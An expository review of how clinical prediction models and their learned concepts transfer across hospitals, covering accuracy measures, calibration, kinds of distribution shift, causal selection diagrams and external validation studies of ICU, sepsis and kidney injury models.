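# Whether clinical AI models and the concepts they learn transfer between hospitals, documentation practices and development teams

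## What it means for a clinical model to transfer

A clinical prediction model is a rule or algorithm that turns facts about a patient, such as age, symptoms, blood pressure and laboratory results, into an estimated risk. The risk may be of a condition the patient already has (is this ovarian tumour malignant?) or of a future event (will this patient die within 30 days of a heart attack?). Some models are short equations that a doctor could work out on paper, and others are neural networks that analyse whole X-ray images. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, count more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease alone, and add that very few of all published models reach routine use.

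Hospitals often use models that were built elsewhere. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, surveyed American hospitals and found that 71% ran predictive AI inside their electronic health record (EHR) in 2024. The EHR is the hospital's digital file on a patient, containing codes, measurements, orders and written notes. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 80% had models from the company that supplies their EHR, 52% had some from other outside developers, and 50% had built some themselves.

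Whether a clinical model transfers involves three questions. The first is whether it stays accurate at another institution. The second is whether the concepts it relies on (human-readable properties such as "is confused") keep their meaning and weight there. The third is whether another team with the same data would have built a similar model. Researchers have tested accuracy many times, but have tested concepts only recently. Most of the evidence about teams comes from studies designed for other purposes.

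### How a team builds a model

*Developing clinical prediction models* (Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues, 2024) divides model development into 13 steps. The steps that matter most for transfer are choosing the patients, defining the outcome, choosing the inputs, fitting the model and testing it.

The choice of patients used to build a model can shift every risk it produces. For example, only about 20% of people with schizophrenia-type disorders would qualify for a typical drug trial, and those who would not qualify are admitted to hospital with psychosis more often. A model built from trial records may therefore underestimate this risk for the patients a psychiatrist sees.

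The outcome a model predicts also needs a definition, and researchers can reasonably define it differently. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a review of 27 studies of delirium models. Researchers in those studies detected delirium in at least ten ways, from formal questionnaires to a ward nurse's observation, so the share of patients recorded as having delirium varied widely.

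Efthimiou and colleagues advise teams to prefer inputs with a known or suspected causal link to the outcome, because these are more likely to work in a new setting. They also advise checking that the model's eventual users will have those inputs available. Teams often skip this check. Of 75 models for multiple sclerosis, 44 needed information that ordinary clinics and hospitals were unlikely to collect.

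Fitting means letting a computer find the weights. In logistic regression, the standard method for yes/no outcomes, each input x gets a weight b, and the model adds them up:

s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The second line converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The starting value b₀ sets the general level of risk, and the other weights set how much each input changes it. Neural networks have far more weights and no formula this easy to read, but they are also trained by adjusting the weights until the predictions match the records.

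Efthimiou and colleagues want these decisions to be shared among clinicians who know the disease, statisticians, people who know the source data, future users and people who have lived with the condition. A hospital that buys a finished model has made none of these decisions.

Researchers without hospital records of their own often use two public databases. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version of MIMIC, which comes from the records of a single Boston hospital and includes its clinical notes. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) introduced eICU, which covers more than 200,000 intensive care admissions at many hospitals across the United States.

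### Measuring accuracy

Accuracy covers several measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The most common measure is the AUROC, which many papers call the c-statistic. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Suppose two patients died, with predicted risks of 60% and 30%, and three survived, with predicted risks of 40%, 20% and 10%. Matching each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The patient who died has the higher predicted risk in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. No single threshold marks a good AUROC in every field. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* that 0.8 might count as high in one field and 0.6 in another where prediction is harder.

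The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women. Dividing all its risk estimates by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but every estimate would then be at most 1%, far below the 10% at which doctors often recommend more extensive surgery.

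This can be detected by measuring calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20% each, about 20 of them should have the outcome. If 30 do, the ratio of observed to expected cases is 1.5 and the model underestimates risk. For ADNEX the ratio was 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than predicted. A ratio near 1 can still mask errors at some risk levels. Riley and colleagues tested a model of death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients and found a ratio of 1.01, but among patients with predicted risks above about 30%, the real risk was 5 to 30 percentage points lower than predicted.

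Doctors usually have to act or not act, so they pick a threshold and treat everyone above it as high risk. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX sorted the 894 women like this:

| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of 10% or more | 414 | 164 |
| Risk below 10% | 20 | 296 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 414 of 578, or 72%.

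PPV is the measure clinicians notice most directly, and it can fall sharply at a new hospital even when the model distinguishes between patients as well as before. Nearly half the women in this group had cancer. At a clinic where only 10% did, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the model would flag 95 of the 100 women with cancer in every 1,000, along with about 321 of the 900 with benign tumours. The PPV would then be 95 out of 416, or 23%.

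### Which patients the test uses

A performance score such as 0.91 means little without knowing which patients' records produced it. The weakest test evaluates a model on the same patients used to develop it. Collins and colleagues show how much this can inflate the score. They used data from a trial of 20,207 injured patients and repeatedly fitted a model that predicted death within 28 days to samples of different sizes, using four real predictors and ten columns of random noise. With all the data, the AUROC was 0.815. In small samples, the same procedure gave anything from 0.7 to just under 1, depending on which patients were in the sample. A model that fits chance patterns in its own data is overfitted.

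Internal validation guards against overfitting by testing a model on held-out patients from the same source. A hospital with 10,000 records might fit a model on 8,000 and test it on the other 2,000, then repeat with different splits until each record has been tested once. This gives a fair estimate of the model's performance on similar patients, but all 10,000 records come from the same wards, laboratories and record system.

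External validation tests the finished model on patients from a different institution or region. The model must stay unchanged. Riley and colleagues stress that refitting it on the new patients and scoring the refitted version does not test the original model. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of sepsis models for intensive care, found that fewer than half of the studies included external validation and that the field relies heavily on the MIMIC and eICU databases.

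Temporal validation tests a model on later patients from the same hospital, for example by fitting it on admissions from 2015 to 2019 and testing it on those from 2020. Efthimiou and colleagues class it as internal validation, while the 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues classes it as external. It is best treated as a separate category, because results from a later year at one hospital are weak evidence about any other hospital. But it does show when a model becomes outdated. EuroSCORE, a model of death after heart surgery, predicted an average risk of 5.6% in Britain and Ireland in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline over the decade, so checking AUROC alone would have missed the growing overestimate.

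Local validation tests a model on patients of the hospital that means to use it. An external test in Leeds is local validation only for Leeds. A hospital in York that wants the model can run it on its own last 3,000 admissions and compare the predictions with what happened. Van Calster and colleagues recommend doing this before any model goes into use. In one of their examples, researchers tested a model that predicts death from covid-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the likely range for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of observed to expected deaths, the likely range was 0.23 to 1.89, so at the next hospital the model could predict more than four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many. In the American survey, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI said they had evaluated the accuracy of at least some of their models,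 and 71% said they had done so for most or all.

### What counts as a concept

The simplest kind of concept is a written yes/no question that somebody answers for each patient, but even then two people can answer differently for the same patient. For example, the Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung (pulmonary embolism), includes the item "an alternative diagnosis is less likely than pulmonary embolism". When two doctors judge the same patient on this item, their agreement is about 0.50 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

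That item explicitly calls for an opinion, so some disagreement is expected. But records also vary on questions that should be factual, such as whether a woman takes hormonal therapy. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 patients and 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals in which the recorded share of users ranged from roughly 0 to 20%, and about a fifth of the variation came from who asked the question. Clinicians with high rates had asked more thoroughly, and the clinicians did not all agree on what counted as hormonal therapy. A model that gives this input a fixed weight therefore applies the same weight to answers that mean different things.

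A concept can also be a feature inside a neural network. The network turns each patient's data into a list of internal numbers, and some pattern in those numbers may vary with something a person can name, such as fluid on the lungs. Nobody specifies this pattern in advance, so researchers look for it after training, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites the internal numbers as many separate features that people can try to interpret one by one.

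A network can learn patterns that are not medical. One network trained to detect hip fractures from X-rays reached an AUROC of 0.78. When it was tested on patients with and without fractures who were matched on age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls, its AUROC fell to 0.67. It fell to 0.52, barely better than chance, when the patients were also matched on how the hospital handled the scan, including the make of scanner and the urgency of the order. This evidence is indirect, because matching does not show what the network computes, but it suggests that the network had learned little about fractures themselves.

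Concepts also include patient subtypes, which are groups an algorithm forms by putting similar patients together. For example, it might divide people with sepsis into four groups, one of them mostly older patients with failing kidneys. These subtypes transfer if repeating the process at another hospital produces the same groups.

### Why the three answers can differ

An invented example shows how transfer of accuracy, transfer of concepts and transfer between teams can differ. Hospital A builds a model to predict which emergency patients will need intensive care within a day. It has two inputs: whether a doctor ordered a lactate test (a blood test for patients who may be going into shock) and whether the notes mention confusion. Doctors at A order the test when a patient worries them. They order it for 70% of the patients who go on to need intensive care and 10% of the rest. They seldom write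 down confusion, so that input gets a small weight and the predictions depend almost entirely on the lactate order. The model's AUROC is about 0.80.

Hospital B uses the same model unchanged. Nurses there draw lactate from every patient on arrival, so a lactate order no longer distinguishes one patient from another. But they also check every patient for confusion, and find it in 75% of those who will need intensive care and 15% of the rest. Confusion is now the only input that varies, so however small its weight, the AUROC is again 0.80. The predicted risks will probably be too high, because every patient gets the points for a lactate order. The model ranks patients as well as it did at hospital A, but it uses a different concept to do so. The two hospitals differ in documentation practice, meaning local habits in what staff measure, order, code and write down.

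Doctors at Hospital C order lactate for the same reasons as doctors at A and write the same sort of notes, so both concepts keep their meaning and the AUROC is again 0.80. But C's case mix (the make-up of its patients by age, illness, severity and route of arrival) is milder. Only 4% of its emergency patients need intensive care, compared with 10% at A. The model gives a patient with a lactate order a risk of about 44%, which was right at A, but the true figure at C is about 23%. Statisticians would call B and C examples of distribution shift, which means any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

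Suppose a second team at hospital A starts from the same records. It includes death as well as intensive care in the outcome, and it uses age and breathing rate instead of the lactate order, which it distrusts because the order reflects a doctor's hunch. This model also reaches 0.80. The second model rates an 80-year-old who is breathing fast and has no lactate order as high risk, while the first rates the same patient as low risk. Researchers use the term model multiplicity when many models have nearly equal accuracy but differ in their inputs or in their predictions for individuals. External validation of the first model alone would not have revealed this, however good the result.

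## Theory: why accuracy changes between hospitals

Some of what happens to a model at a new hospital follows from probability alone, before anyone runs a test. Let X stand for the model's inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and Y for the outcome. Four quantities describe a hospital's patients:

- P(X) is how common each combination of inputs is.
- P(Y) is how common the outcome is, or its prevalence.
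- P(Y|X) is the risk of the outcome among patients with given inputs.
- P(X|Y) is the pattern of inputs among patients who have the outcome, and among those who do not.

Van Amsterdam (2024) points out in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that calibration and the AUROC depend on different conditional distributions. Calibration depends on P(Y|X) because it compares predicted risks with real ones. The AUROC depends on P(X|Y) because it compares the scores of patients who have the outcome with the scores of those who do not. A model whose risks were right for every kind of patient therefore stays right at a new hospital with the same P(Y|X), while any model keeps its AUROC at a hospital with the same P(X|Y).

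*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) gives clinical examples of the main kinds of distribution shift that machine-learning researchers have named.

| What changes | Usual name | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case mix, P(X), with the same P(Y\|X) | Covariate shift | Can rise or fall | Holds |
| Prevalence, P(Y), with the same P(X\|Y) | Prior-probability or label shift | Holds | Breaks |
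| The risk that goes with given inputs, P(Y\|X) | Concept shift | Can rise, fall or hold | Breaks |
| The way staff measure X or Y | Domain or acquisition shift | Depends on the change | Usually breaks |

Hospitals usually differ in several of these ways at once, and Wan and colleagues define the shifts so that they can overlap. But each shift harms accuracy differently, so it helps to consider them one at a time.

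### Case mix

Suppose general practitioners use a model that predicts heart attacks and strokes from age and diabetes, and a diabetes clinic adopts it. Every patient at the clinic has diabetes, so diabetes status no longer distinguishes one patient from another, and the AUROC falls. But a 60-year-old with diabetes may well have the same risk in both places, in which case the predicted risks are still right.

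A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. A model correctly gives half of a hospital's intensive care patients a 10% risk of death and the other half a 50% risk. Of 200 patients, 10 in the low-risk group die and 50 in the high-risk group. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.74. A referral centre treats the same two kinds of patient, but 180 of its 200 are high-risk. Every predicted risk is still correct, but the AUROC falls to 0.57 because a random patient who died and a random survivor now usually come from the same risk group. If a model moved in the other direction, its AUROC would rise from 0.57 to 0.74 even though the model had not improved.

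Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a model with a single input whose true weight was 3 at both hospitals. When the input's standard deviation was 25% smaller at the second hospital, the AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88. They also simulated a hospital where the true weight was only 2 but the standard deviation was 50% larger. There the AUROC stayed at 0.92 because the greater variety of patients offset the model's error, so the AUROC alone would not have shown that the model was wrong. For example, a patient whose input is 1 gets a predicted risk of 95% when the true risk is 88%.

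Nieboer and colleagues separate the two effects with a benchmark called the model-based c-statistic. This is the AUROC the model would have at the new hospital if its predicted risks were exactly right, and it is calculated by simulating each patient's outcome from the model's predicted risk. They tried this on a model of death within six months of a brain injury, which had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial that supplied its data and between 0.64 and 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one of those studies the AUROC was 0.69, only 0.02 lower than in the trial, but the benchmark was 0.77, so the model should have done much better on such varied patients. In another the AUROC was 0.68 and the benchmark was 0.69, so the narrower mix of patients explained nearly all of the fall.

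Case mix also affects accuracy in real patients, not just in simulations. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC was 0.76 on the original patients and 0.64 on new patients from clinical trials, who tend to be similar to one another. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the 0.64 to 0.68, so case mix accounted for about a third of the drop. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets* reports that the AUROC of one coronary heart disease model rose by about 0.05 for each five-year increase in the standard deviation of age.

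A model stays calibrated when the case mix changes only if its predicted risks were correct for every kind of patient the new hospital treats. An error in the predictions for people over 85 has little effect at a hospital that rarely admits them but a large effect at one that admits many. If the developers had only adult patients, good calibration in their data is no evidence that the model will be calibrated at a children's hospital.

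### Prevalence

Heart attacks are rarer among people who take their chest pain to a general practitioner than among those at a cardiac centre. Suppose this is the only difference, so that people with the disease have the same signs in both places, and so do people without it. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC then stay the same but PPV falls, as in the earlier ADNEX example. Here is a model with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, applied to 1,000 patients at each of two hospitals:

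| | 7% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 70 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 42 | 12 |
| False alarms | 93 | 98 |
| PPV | 42/135 = 31% | 12/110 = 11% |

The predicted risks are also too high at the second hospital, but arithmetic can correct them. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so a risk of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of disease are the prevalence odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common that patient's inputs are among people with the disease than among people without it. The likelihood ratio depends only on P(X|Y), which has not changed, so only the prevalence odds need replacing:

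new odds = 0.25 × (0.02/0.98) ÷ (0.07/0.93) = 0.25 × 0.271 = 0.068

new risk = 0.068/1.068 = about 6%

In a logistic regression, this lowers the starting value b₀ by 1.3 and leaves the other weights unchanged. Adjusting only b₀ is the simplest form of logistic recalibration. The same rule applies to the invented hospital C, where a predicted 44% should have been 23%.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) sets out the derivation, and at least one current tool applies it. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes a web application that predicts whether an infection will resist antibiotics before the laboratory culture is ready. An outside hospital can enter its own resistance rate, and the application shifts every prediction to match. This requires an accurate local prevalence, which Wan and colleagues warn is hard to get in practice.

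The odds correction also requires that only prevalence has changed, which is doubtful. Wan and colleagues give the example of a model for deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg) that was developed on hospital patients and had lower sensitivity and specificity in general practice. A change in prevalence alone cannot alter sensitivity or specificity, so the patients probably differed in other ways too, although Wan and colleagues present the example as a prevalence shift. The ovarian tumour models that Van Calster and colleagues discuss show a similar pattern. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour and the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95. At other centres, 10% of patients had a malignant tumour and the AUROCs ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. Researchers call this the spectrum effect, and a plausible reason is that places with more disease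 also see more advanced disease, which is easier to recognise. The odds correction is therefore best treated as a first approximation.

### Prognosis and diagnosis

Van Amsterdam argues that whether a hospital should expect the case-mix pattern or the prevalence pattern depends on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs. In prognosis, the inputs usually help cause the outcome, as age and cholesterol contribute to later heart attacks. Hospitals attract people of different ages, but the risk at a given age and cholesterol level stays the same, so calibration should stay the same while the AUROC changes. In diagnosis, the disease causes the inputs, as a heart attack causes chest pain. The disease produces the same signs at every hospital, but the share of patients who have it differs, so calibration should change while the AUROC stays the same.

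Van Amsterdam checked this against 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The relative change in AUROC had about eight times as much variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. This support is weak because only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and many diagnostic models use inputs such as age, which the disease does not cause. The data also had no usable calibration figures, so half of the prediction went untested.

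Surprisingly, the theory implies that a model whose AUROC and calibration both stay stable at a new hospital has shown weaker evidence of robustness than one for which only one of them does, because the most likely explanation is that the two hospitals have similar patients. Van Amsterdam writes that stability in both "proves" this, which is too strong, since a footnote in the same paper gives an example of a change in case mix that affects neither.

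### What a sign means

Treatment can change the risk associated with a sign. Suppose the invented intensive care model is used at a third hospital, which has 100 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients and a treatment that cuts deaths in the high-risk group from 50% to 10%. The model predicts 60 deaths, but only 20 occur. Its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance, because the two groups now die equally often. If the treatment had instead cut everyone's odds of death by the same factor, the model would still have ranked patients correctly by risk, and only its calibration would have worsened.

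Van Calster and colleagues note that using a model can itself make its predictions less accurate, because staff may act on its warnings and prevent some of the deaths it predicted.

Referral has a similar effect. Wan and colleagues compared sleep measurements in the general population with those of patients referred to a sleep clinic for suspected sleep apnoea (repeated pauses in breathing). Matching people from the general population to the clinic's patients on every recorded characteristic did not give equivalent predictions. Doctors refer patients for reasons that the records do not fully capture, so two people who look identical in the data can have different risks. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) adds intensity of follow-up as a cause, since a centre that examines patients more often may also find more relapses.

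No general formula corrects for this kind of change. The hospital needs to observe its own patients' outcomes and use them to re-estimate at least part of the relationship.

### Measurement

Two hospitals can also record identical patients differently. For example, one may weigh patients while the other asks them their weight, or the two may use glucose meters from different manufacturers. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues simulated hundreds of such mismatches in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (2019).

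If a measuring device at the new hospital reads too high by the same amount for every patient, a logistic model's predicted risks all shift, but it ranks patients as before, so its AUROC is unchanged. If the new measurements are noisier, both the ranking and the predicted risks become less accurate. In one set of simulations with a single, noisier input, the average AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.66, and high predicted risks became far too high and low ones far too low.

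More precise measurements at a new hospital can also make a model's risk estimates worse, even while improving how it ranks patients. When the new hospital measured more precisely than the original one, the average AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.75, but the predicted risks were not extreme enough. In noisy data, a very high reading is often partly an error, so fitting gives the input a small weight, which is too small for precise readings.

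The outcome can have the same problem. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven expert radiologists judged whether 100 chest X-rays showed pneumonia, and all seven agreed on only 52. A model trained on one radiologist's labels would score differently when tested against another's, even on the same images.

Staff also choose which patients to measure. *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) calls this selective measurement when the decision to record an input depends on the patient's condition, as with the lactate orders at the invented hospital A. For this reason, *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) recommends that external validation consider differences in measurement practice as well as in patients.

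### Selection diagrams

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) gives a formal way to state when a result from one population holds in another. An analyst draws a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, then adds a marker, S, pointing at every variable whose causes might work differently in the two populations. The analyst assumes that any variable without an S arises in the same way in both.

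A prediction model's risks carry over unchanged if Y is independent of S given the inputs X, or P(Y|X,S) = P(Y|X). A shift in case mix (S → X → Y) meets this condition because S affects the outcome only through the inputs, but a shift in prevalence (S → Y → X) does not.

The method becomes more useful when there are hidden variables. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, consider a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking is a cause of cancer, and doctors also prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease, but the records leave smoking out:

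smoking → lung cancer → chest pain

smoking → aspirin → chest pain

S → aspirin

The S is there because prescribing habits differ between hospitals. An aspirin prescription is a clue to smoking, and so to cancer, where doctors give aspirin mainly to smokers, but it is a much weaker clue where they give it to most older patients. Leaving aspirin out of the model does not help, because aspirin relieves pain, so how strongly chest pain indicates cancer also depends on who takes aspirin. The only choice of inputs that gives a risk sure to hold at every hospital is to use none and give every patient the same average risk.

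Subbaswamy and colleagues get around this by building the prediction only from parts that should be the same at every hospital:

risk of cancer ∝ P(cancer) × P(chest pain | cancer, aspirin)

The prediction still accounts for the possibility that aspirin is dulling a patient's pain, but no longer uses the prescription to infer whether the patient smokes. The prediction relies on the diagram being right, including the assumption that cancer is equally common at both hospitals.

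Relying on background knowledge is the main practical difficulty. Pearl and Bareinboim accept that the analyst needs enough of it to say where two populations may differ, and data cannot always supply it. In one of their examples, researchers want to apply the results of a treatment trial in Los Angeles to New York. The effect depends on age, but the records contain only language skill, which rises with age and is distributed differently in the two cities. The recorded data are compatible with two explanations. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn languages earlier, the average effect carries over unchanged. If they are older, it may need adjusting.

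A hospital that buys a model usually doesn't know how doctors at the original hospital prescribed drugs, ordered tests and decided whom to admit, or how its own doctors differ on each. An analyst who knows none of this has to put an S on every variable, so no result from the original hospital can be carried over to the new one.

Partial knowledge of how hospitals differ can still help. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) uses selection diagrams to represent common differences between imaging datasets and groups those differences by remedy. A well-fitted model can handle a change in patients' ages or sexes, provided the training data covered them, and a hospital that knows how common the disease is among its own patients can correct for a difference in prevalence. If two hospitals label the same scan by different rules, someone may have to relabel the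 images. If the disease itself looks different in the body, correcting for this requires strong assumptions about how its appearance differs.

### Is any model ever "validated"?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patient populations vary, measurements vary, and both change over time. Patients vary even when every centre follows the same entry rules. In the ovarian tumour study, the average age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56. A good result at one hospital therefore shows that the model worked at that hospital, in that period, with its way of measuring things.

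External validation is still worth doing. Van Calster and colleagues say that good results at dozens of hospitals would not guarantee a good result at the next, but they want more validation studies and fewer new models. Drug trials have the same limitation and are still worth running. The argument refutes only the claim that a model has been validated once and for all. Van Calster and colleagues are especially critical of researchers who declare success because the AUROC at a single new site exceeded 0.7 or 0.8.

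Repeated validation can measure how much performance varies. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* compared several models across many groups of patients. The 4C Mortality Score had a pooled AUROC of 0.80, with a likely range of 0.72 to 0.86 in a new group. The covid-19 model described earlier had nearly the same average but a range of 0.63 to 0.87. A hospital choosing between them has good reason to prefer the 4C score, because its worst plausible result is much better. A single external validation of each model could easily have ranked them in the wrong order. The 4C range is less certain, however, because it is based on only six groups, compared with 24 for the other model.

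The meaning of a validation result also depends on where the model will be used. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's faults from differences between patients by sorting new patients by how closely they resemble the original ones. It does this with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild the original patients' records. If the autoencoder rebuilds a new patient's record badly, that patient is unlike the original ones. The paper applies this method to models that predict death after a heart valve procedure in the Netherlands. In some tests, the model did poorly overall but as well as at its original hospital for certain subgroups. In others, an acceptable overall result hid serious failures in a subgroup. Poor results on unfamiliar patients are a minor concern if the model will only be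 used at its original hospital, but they are a reason not to use it at a hospital with many such patients.

A hospital can avoid much of this interpretation by testing the model on its own patients, but the result goes out of date, as happened with EuroSCORE. Kidney injury models built from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals drifted in the same way up to 2012, as the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A single check in 2004 would have missed most of that drift, which is why some researchers now call for recurring local validation.

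## Retrospective tests: trained at one hospital, tested at another

Most evidence about transfer between hospitals comes from retrospective tests, which are external validation on another institution's existing records. Most models are never tested this way, even though these tests need no new patients, don't affect anyone's care, and cost far less than putting a model into use.

*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of machine-learning models that predict deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 (14.7%) tested a model at a hospital in a different place, although the share rose from 7% of studies published in 2018 to 24% in 2022. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found external tests in 14 of 47 studies of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss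 of kidney function. For delirium, *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found external results in 12 of 29 studies. The share for delirium is higher partly because that review included studies that only tested an existing model, which Shi and colleagues left out.

### The typical loss

In the intensive care review, the AUROC was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospital than in internal validation. With that average drop, a model that scored 0.85 in internal validation would score about 0.81 at the new hospital, which many hospitals could accept. But the AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in about half of the studies, and by 0.391 in the worst case, while it rose by more than 0.05 in about one in twenty. It can rise when patients at the new hospital are more varied, because a more varied group is easier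 to rank.

Some of the average loss is probably not caused by the change of hospital. When a study compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one that did best in internal validation. Chance usually inflates the best score a little, so it would tend to drop on any new patients, even from the same wards.

Even for a single condition, the kidney models varied widely in how well they transferred. Shi and colleagues list one model whose AUROC went from 0.902 to 0.889 on outside patients, another that went from 0.853 to 0.755, and a third that went from 0.787 to 0.656. One team tested its model on two outside groups. The AUROC was 0.799 in internal testing, 0.763 in the first outside group and 0.676 in the second, so a team with only the first group would have concluded that the model transferred well. Another model's AUROC appears to have risen from 0.940 to 0.951,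 but its reported sensitivity and specificity are both 1.000. Perfect sensitivity and specificity would give an AUROC of 1, so these figures can't all describe the same test. Shi and colleagues rated 44 of the 47 studies at high risk of bias.

### Large losses

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network trained on MIMIC-IV, which has 67,056 intensive care stays from Boston. Every hour, the model estimates a patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, within the next six hours. The researchers ran it unchanged on 40,132 stays from eight intensive care units at the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. Its AUROC was 0.84 in Boston and 0.67 in Berlin.

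If each hospital set the threshold for 80% sensitivity and silenced the alarm for four hours each time it went off, a patient with sepsis would trigger about 4.3 alarms a day at either hospital. A patient without sepsis would trigger about 1.4 a day in Boston but 3.4 in Berlin, so a nurse in Berlin could infer little from an alarm about whether the patient had sepsis.

Part of the fall in AUROC comes from how the researchers defined sepsis. The standard definition requires a suspected infection, meaning the patient received antibiotics and staff sent samples for culture. The Berlin data had no culture records, so Do and colleagues counted an infection as suspected if the patient received antibiotics for at least three days. In the Boston data, 26% of the patients with sepsis had received antibiotics for less than three days, so they would not have counted as having sepsis in Berlin. The model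 had therefore learned to predict a somewhat different outcome from the one used to test it.

Timing explains another part of the gap. Patients without sepsis contributed every hour of their stay to the Boston score, including the stable hours before discharge, when almost any model could correctly rate them as low risk. When the researchers compared patients with and without sepsis over similar periods after admission, the Boston AUROC fell by 0.06 and the Berlin AUROC hardly changed. This shrinks the gap from 0.17 to about 0.11, still three times the average loss in the intensive care review.

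The neural network beat a simpler logistic regression at every time horizon in Boston, but in Berlin the logistic regression came close to it and sometimes did better. One possible reason is that the network's inputs included a marker for whether each measurement was missing. Do and colleagues warn that such markers, like the lactate orders in the earlier example, can reflect local habits.

In *When Validation Fails*, Azam and Singh (2025) report an even more complete failure. They used 7,167 patients from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database, to build a model that uses other measurements to estimate a patient's average blood pressure in intensive care. Because blood pressure is a number, not a yes/no outcome, they measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation between patients that the model explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than giving every patient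 the group's average, and a negative value is worse still. For systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), R² was 0.248 in Boston and −0.024 in 1,060 patients from eICU. The typical error rose from 14.8 to 18.7 mmHg.

eICU lacked six of the model's 22 inputs, so Azam and Singh filled them in with typical Boston values. To check whether this had caused the failure, they built a second model from only the 16 inputs that both databases record. Its R² fell from 0.214 on the Boston data to −0.115 on eICU. They conclude that the relationship between blood pressure and the other measurements differs between hospitals.

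They may be right, but the second experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The second model had a smaller typical error in eICU than the first (17.3 mmHg compared with 18.7) but a worse R². That can happen only if blood pressure varied less among the patients in the second test, so the two tests can't have used the same patients. The researchers also extracted records for 5,000 eICU patients and kept only the 1,060 with complete data, who may be unusual. Finally, a model that explained only a quarter of the variation at the hospital where it was trained had little room to get worse.

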